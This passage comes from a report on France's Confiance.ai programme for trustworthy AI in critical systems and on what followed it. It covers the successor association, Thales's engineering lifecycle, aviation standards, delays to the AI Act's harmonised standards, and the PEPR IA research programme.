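Other endorsements are equally hard to test. Antoine Leblanc, an AI specialist at Renault, told ActuIA that the programme's tools made the company's processes more robust, but gave no measurements. In Thales' *Building Trustworthy AI for Critical Systems*, company researcher Fateh Kaakai expressed confidence in an engineering process rather than reporting a test result or certificate, saying that passengers could board an aircraft with AI inside because a framework for integrating it safely was in place.

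### Prototypes and confidential data

Braunschweig and colleagues had been more cautious in 2022. They wrote that many of the AI features in the use cases were prototypes or still under development, and did not expect companies to put them into critical systems soon. They thought the main challenge would be to connect the safety requirements of a whole system with technical solutions for one component. Some of the programme's tools were also at an early stage. IRT SystemX's brochure listed TADkit, a toolbox for detecting anomalies in measurements over time, at technology readiness level 3 out of 9, which normally means an experimental proof of concept.

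Confidentiality was another obstacle. A company that supplied a use case had to share its data, source code and development process, which could give away trade secrets. It could offer public data or a well-known network instead, but these rarely came with the quality records the programme needed to assess its methods.

The programme answered that partners could test the methods in-house and report any shortcomings. Braunschweig and colleagues considered these private trials almost more useful than shared ones, because success would show that the methods worked on problems they had not been designed for. Private trials are a good test for the company concerned, but outsiders cannot check the results, and companies have little reason to publicise failures.

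Carmakers face a similar problem when they buy smart cameras from suppliers, because they may have no access to the code or training data. For these products, the programme expected to give carmakers good questions to ask the supplier, more than technical tools to answer them.

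## What followed the programme in France and Europe?

Confiance.ai's partners released their methods and tools to the public in March 2024 and announced a foundation to maintain them. The programme ended that September. After the AI Action Summit of February 2025, ActuIA reported that the partners still planned to maintain the results, help companies across Europe use them and continue the research.

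The foundation became the European Trustworthy AI Association. *Empowering European Industry with Trustworthy AI engineering* (2025), the association's paper, reports that it inherited one methodology, more than 130 guidelines and 50 tools. The programme's catalogue had listed more tools, but it included outside software, so the lower number does not necessarily mean that the partners abandoned any of their own.

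### The European Trustworthy AI Association

Six founders of Confiance.ai (Air Liquide, IRT SystemX, Naval Group, Safran, Sopra Steria and Thales) prepared the association during a one-year trial, with support from France 2030. They tested a membership scheme and issued about 30 open-source releases in four quarterly rounds. The association was founded in Brussels in September 2025 as an international non-profit organisation. By November more than 30 organisations had joined, including research laboratories from eight countries.

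Confiance.ai's other seven founders, among them Airbus, Renault and the CEA, did not lead the trial. It is unclear whether the CEA joined later. CEA-List's *A European strategy* does not mention this alliance, but it lists only some of the institute's European alliances. According to its *Rapport scientifique 2025*, CEA-List took third place in the association's competition on Renault's weld photographs, but outsiders could also enter, so this doesn't show that the CEA had joined.

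Members work in groups on science, standards and industrial use. They share the cost of maintaining the tools and of supporting and training engineers. The November 2025 summary gives no budget or membership fees, so it is hard to judge whether members could keep 50 tools up to date without state money.

### Maintenance and use of the tools

The 30 releases are good evidence that the tools were still being developed in 2025. The evidence for 2026 is weaker. b2match's *European Trustworthy AI Association*, a profile for a European matchmaking event, mentions continuous updates, but members usually write such profiles themselves.

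All the users that IRT SystemX named in its 2025 brochure were founders of the programme, so the brochure does not show adoption by any company that had not helped pay for the tools. Air Liquide used NeuralDE in production, Thales and Safran had tried DebiAI, and Air Liquide and Naval Group had supplied trial problems for TADkit. The CEA helped develop TADkit and DQM, a library that measures such things as how well a dataset covers the conditions in which a product will work.

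Outsiders made more than a thousand submissions to the weld competition over a few months, and the overall trust score, which combined measures chosen by the industrial sponsor, rose from 30 to 85. The score rates the competitors' classifiers, so it is not evidence that the competitors used the programme's software.

In September 2024, IRT SystemX and the engineering school CentraleSupélec also started a specialised master's degree in trustworthy AI that draws on some of the programme's knowledge. The first class had 12 students.

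### Aviation standards and a joint label

In 2022 Confiance.ai made an agreement with EUROCAE, which writes technical standards for aviation in Europe. The same year the programme planned a joint label for trustworthy AI with VDE, a German engineering association that also tests and certifies products.

EUROCAE already had a working group on AI, WG-114, which had published a statement of concerns in 2021. With a committee of the American standards body SAE, the group was drafting AS 6983, one of the two documents on which the programme based the order of steps in its methodology. Thales and Airbus co-chair WG-114. In an article about its 2026 engineering paper, Thales described the group as still defining the first AI standard for aeronautics. The cooperation continued, but the same companies were involved on both sides, so it is hard to tell what the agreement itself added.

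The label seems to have merged into a wider scheme. By 2025 the partners wanted their new foundation to help create a European system for evaluating and labelling AI through the AI Trust Alliance, which IRT SystemX also supported. The association's description of its services that November did not include a label. Companies could get methods for preparing evidence, but they still lacked a mark from a trusted third party, which Braunschweig and colleagues had listed among the social causes of trust.

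### Thales's engineering lifecycle

In *End-to-End Trustworthy AI Engineering Lifecycle for Critical Systems*, published in January 2026, Thales, a founding member, describes how it now proposes to build AI into its products. Its main proposal is a layer of "algorithm engineering" between designing the whole system and writing software or designing hardware.

Engineers traditionally picture development as a V, going down from requirements to detailed design and back up through tests of each level. Thales uses a W, made of two such Vs. The first V follows much the same steps as Confiance.ai's methodology and ends with a model verified on development computers. In the second, engineers put that model on the processor the product will use. They repeat the earlier tests there and measure response time, memory use and power consumption to catch any errors the transfer introduced.

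The paper draws on Confiance.ai in a few places. Its diagram of the W comes from the programme's online guide. It also describes the programme's method for assessing trust, which breaks trust into attributes, finds an indicator for each and combines the results. But only two of the 13 references are to Confiance.ai's work, and most of the others concern aviation. Thales dates its approach to 2019, before the programme began. The influence probably ran in both directions, since the first author, Juliette Mattioli, had chaired the programme's steering committee.

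Thales also goes beyond the end-to-end methodology by covering symbolic and hybrid AI and products that need frequent updates. For example, an enemy may camouflage its tanks overnight, so that a recognition system misses them the next morning. The paper acknowledges that engineers could not repeat the whole W for every such update, and calls for research with the certifying authorities on which parts they could safely skip.

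Fateh Kaakai, one of the co-authors, said that flight controls in commercial aircraft contain no AI and that the European Union Aviation Safety Agency did not currently envisage authorising it for the most critical functions. In 2021 Mattioli and Gelin had planned for the programme to reach highly critical applications by 2024.

### The AI Act and its late standards

In December 2022, Terrier expected harmonised standards to be ready by December 2024. The Commission formally requested the standards in May 2023 and set a deadline of April 2025, four months after Terrier's date, according to European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline updated in October 2026. CEN and CENELEC, the bodies responsible, missed that deadline and the next one.

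CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025) announced exceptional measures, including having a small group of experts finish six of the most delayed drafts. Several standards will still not arrive until about April 2027, according to CADE's *Commission prepares fallback guidelines amid delays to technical standards*.

| Target date | Origin of the date | Outcome |
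|---|---|---|
| December 2024 | Terrier's slides, December 2022 | No harmonised standard |
| April 2025 | Commission's request, May 2023 | Missed |
| August 2025 | Revised request, June 2025 | Missed |
| End of 2026 | CEN and CENELEC, October 2025 | One standard in force by 21 October 2026 |
| April 2027 | Expectation for several standards, reported by CADE | Still to come |

The standard in force is EN 18286, which CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026) presents as the first to support the AI Act. According to Digital Policy Alert, it took legal effect on 14 October 2026, 22 months after Terrier's date. It covers quality management, meaning how a company that provides AI systems organises and controls its work. Terrier wanted standards to specify how much evidence is enough to qualify a learned component, which a management standard mostly does not do.

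The Commission is drafting guidelines in case the other standards are late again. Companies could follow these guidelines, but doing so would not give them the presumption of compliance that comes with following a harmonised standard.

The delay has already changed the law itself. Parliament and the Council approved an amendment in June 2026, according to the Council of the EU (2026), and it entered into force on 27 July. Most obligations for high-risk systems had been due to apply from 2 August 2026, as White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* explains. The new dates are:

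- 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems in sensitive areas such as employment, education and law enforcement
- 2 August 2028 for high-risk AI inside products that other EU laws already regulate

One official reason for the postponement was that standards were not ready. This supports Terrier's view that regulation and standards depend on each other, though he had hoped that each would help the other progress.

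A small group of established experts can finish a text sooner, but it may narrow the range of people who influence it. Gornet had already found large multinationals over-represented. On 27 November 2026, the European Ombudsman's *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI* (2026) reported that the Ombudswoman, Teresa Anjinho, had asked the Commission for more openness in the standards work.

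### Generative AI

Confiance.ai did not study generative AI, which produces text, images or other content. The partners had drawn up their roadmap before ChatGPT appeared in late 2022. The second edition of their white paper, *Towards the engineering of trustworthy AI applications for critical systems*, suggests that some results would still apply to generative AI. Its examples are work on diffusion models, which generate images by gradually removing noise, and experience with one use case in language processing.

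The language case was probably Renault's opinion mining, which Terrier had included in his 2022 slides. Opinion mining sorts comments into a few categories, so engineers can compare its answers with labels, whereas a model that drafts repair instructions may have many acceptable answers and many dangerous ones. The end-to-end methodology also starts from a defined task and operating conditions, which a general-purpose model lacks until a company limits it to a particular job. The programme's advice on data and on monitoring in service should transfer to such models more easily than its robustness tests.

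The partners chose the use of generative AI to manage technical knowledge as one of their next research subjects. In June 2026, 21 months after Confiance.ai ended, IRT SystemX launched a project called CSIA ("Trust in AI Systems"). Its *Industrial and responsible AI* (2026) describes the project as covering generative and hybrid AI through about ten industrial use cases. Thales's lifecycle has separate processes for machine learning, symbolic AI and hybrid AI, but none for generative AI, which it mentions in a footnote.

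CEA-List moved into the field sooner, mostly by building models and applications. In its report on 2024, CEA-List (2025) announced a new joint laboratory with Thales and first place in a competition on large language models run by the DGA, the French defence procurement agency. In January 2026 it began programmes on coordinating AI agents and on adapting language models to specialised work. Its safety research includes methods for measuring and reducing political bias in language models, and it contributes to a national programme on AI evaluation and security. This work is useful but still some way from a method for certifying a generative component in a critical system.

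European standards offer little help with the underlying models. By October 2026 the Commission had requested no standards on general-purpose AI. It instead referred developers to a code of practice, which does not carry the same legal presumption as a standard.

### PEPR IA and Terrier's latest post

Terrier's documented responsibilities were in PEPR IA, a state programme for research on the foundations of AI. According to SIDO, he helped to set it up and leads it for the CEA, alongside Inria and the CNRS, France's national centre for scientific research. It has €73 million, compared with Confiance.ai's €45 million. CEA-List helps to lead five of its nine projects. About 200 researchers take part, and there are plans to recruit another 200 doctoral students and postdoctoral researchers.

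PEPR IA gives priority to AI that is safe, frugal, embedded in equipment or decentralised. In his December 2022 lecture, Terrier had named frugal and decentralised AI as the two main problems emerging beyond trust. One of his examples was a fleet of cars that learned to estimate their speed from vibrations. Each car retrained the model on its own data, which made it more accurate for that car. Combining the cars' models made the shared one more robust, and no car had to send raw data to a central server. The overlap suggests that Terrier helped to shape the programme's priorities, but the CNRS and Inria also led it, and frugal AI was already part of French national strategy.

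The latest record of Terrier's position, a SIDO biography on a page listing the fair's 2025 partners, describes him as a research director at the CEA, its Senior Fellow for artificial intelligence, and programme director at CEA-List. This fits the institute's 2025 figures, which include three senior fellows, one of them for AI.
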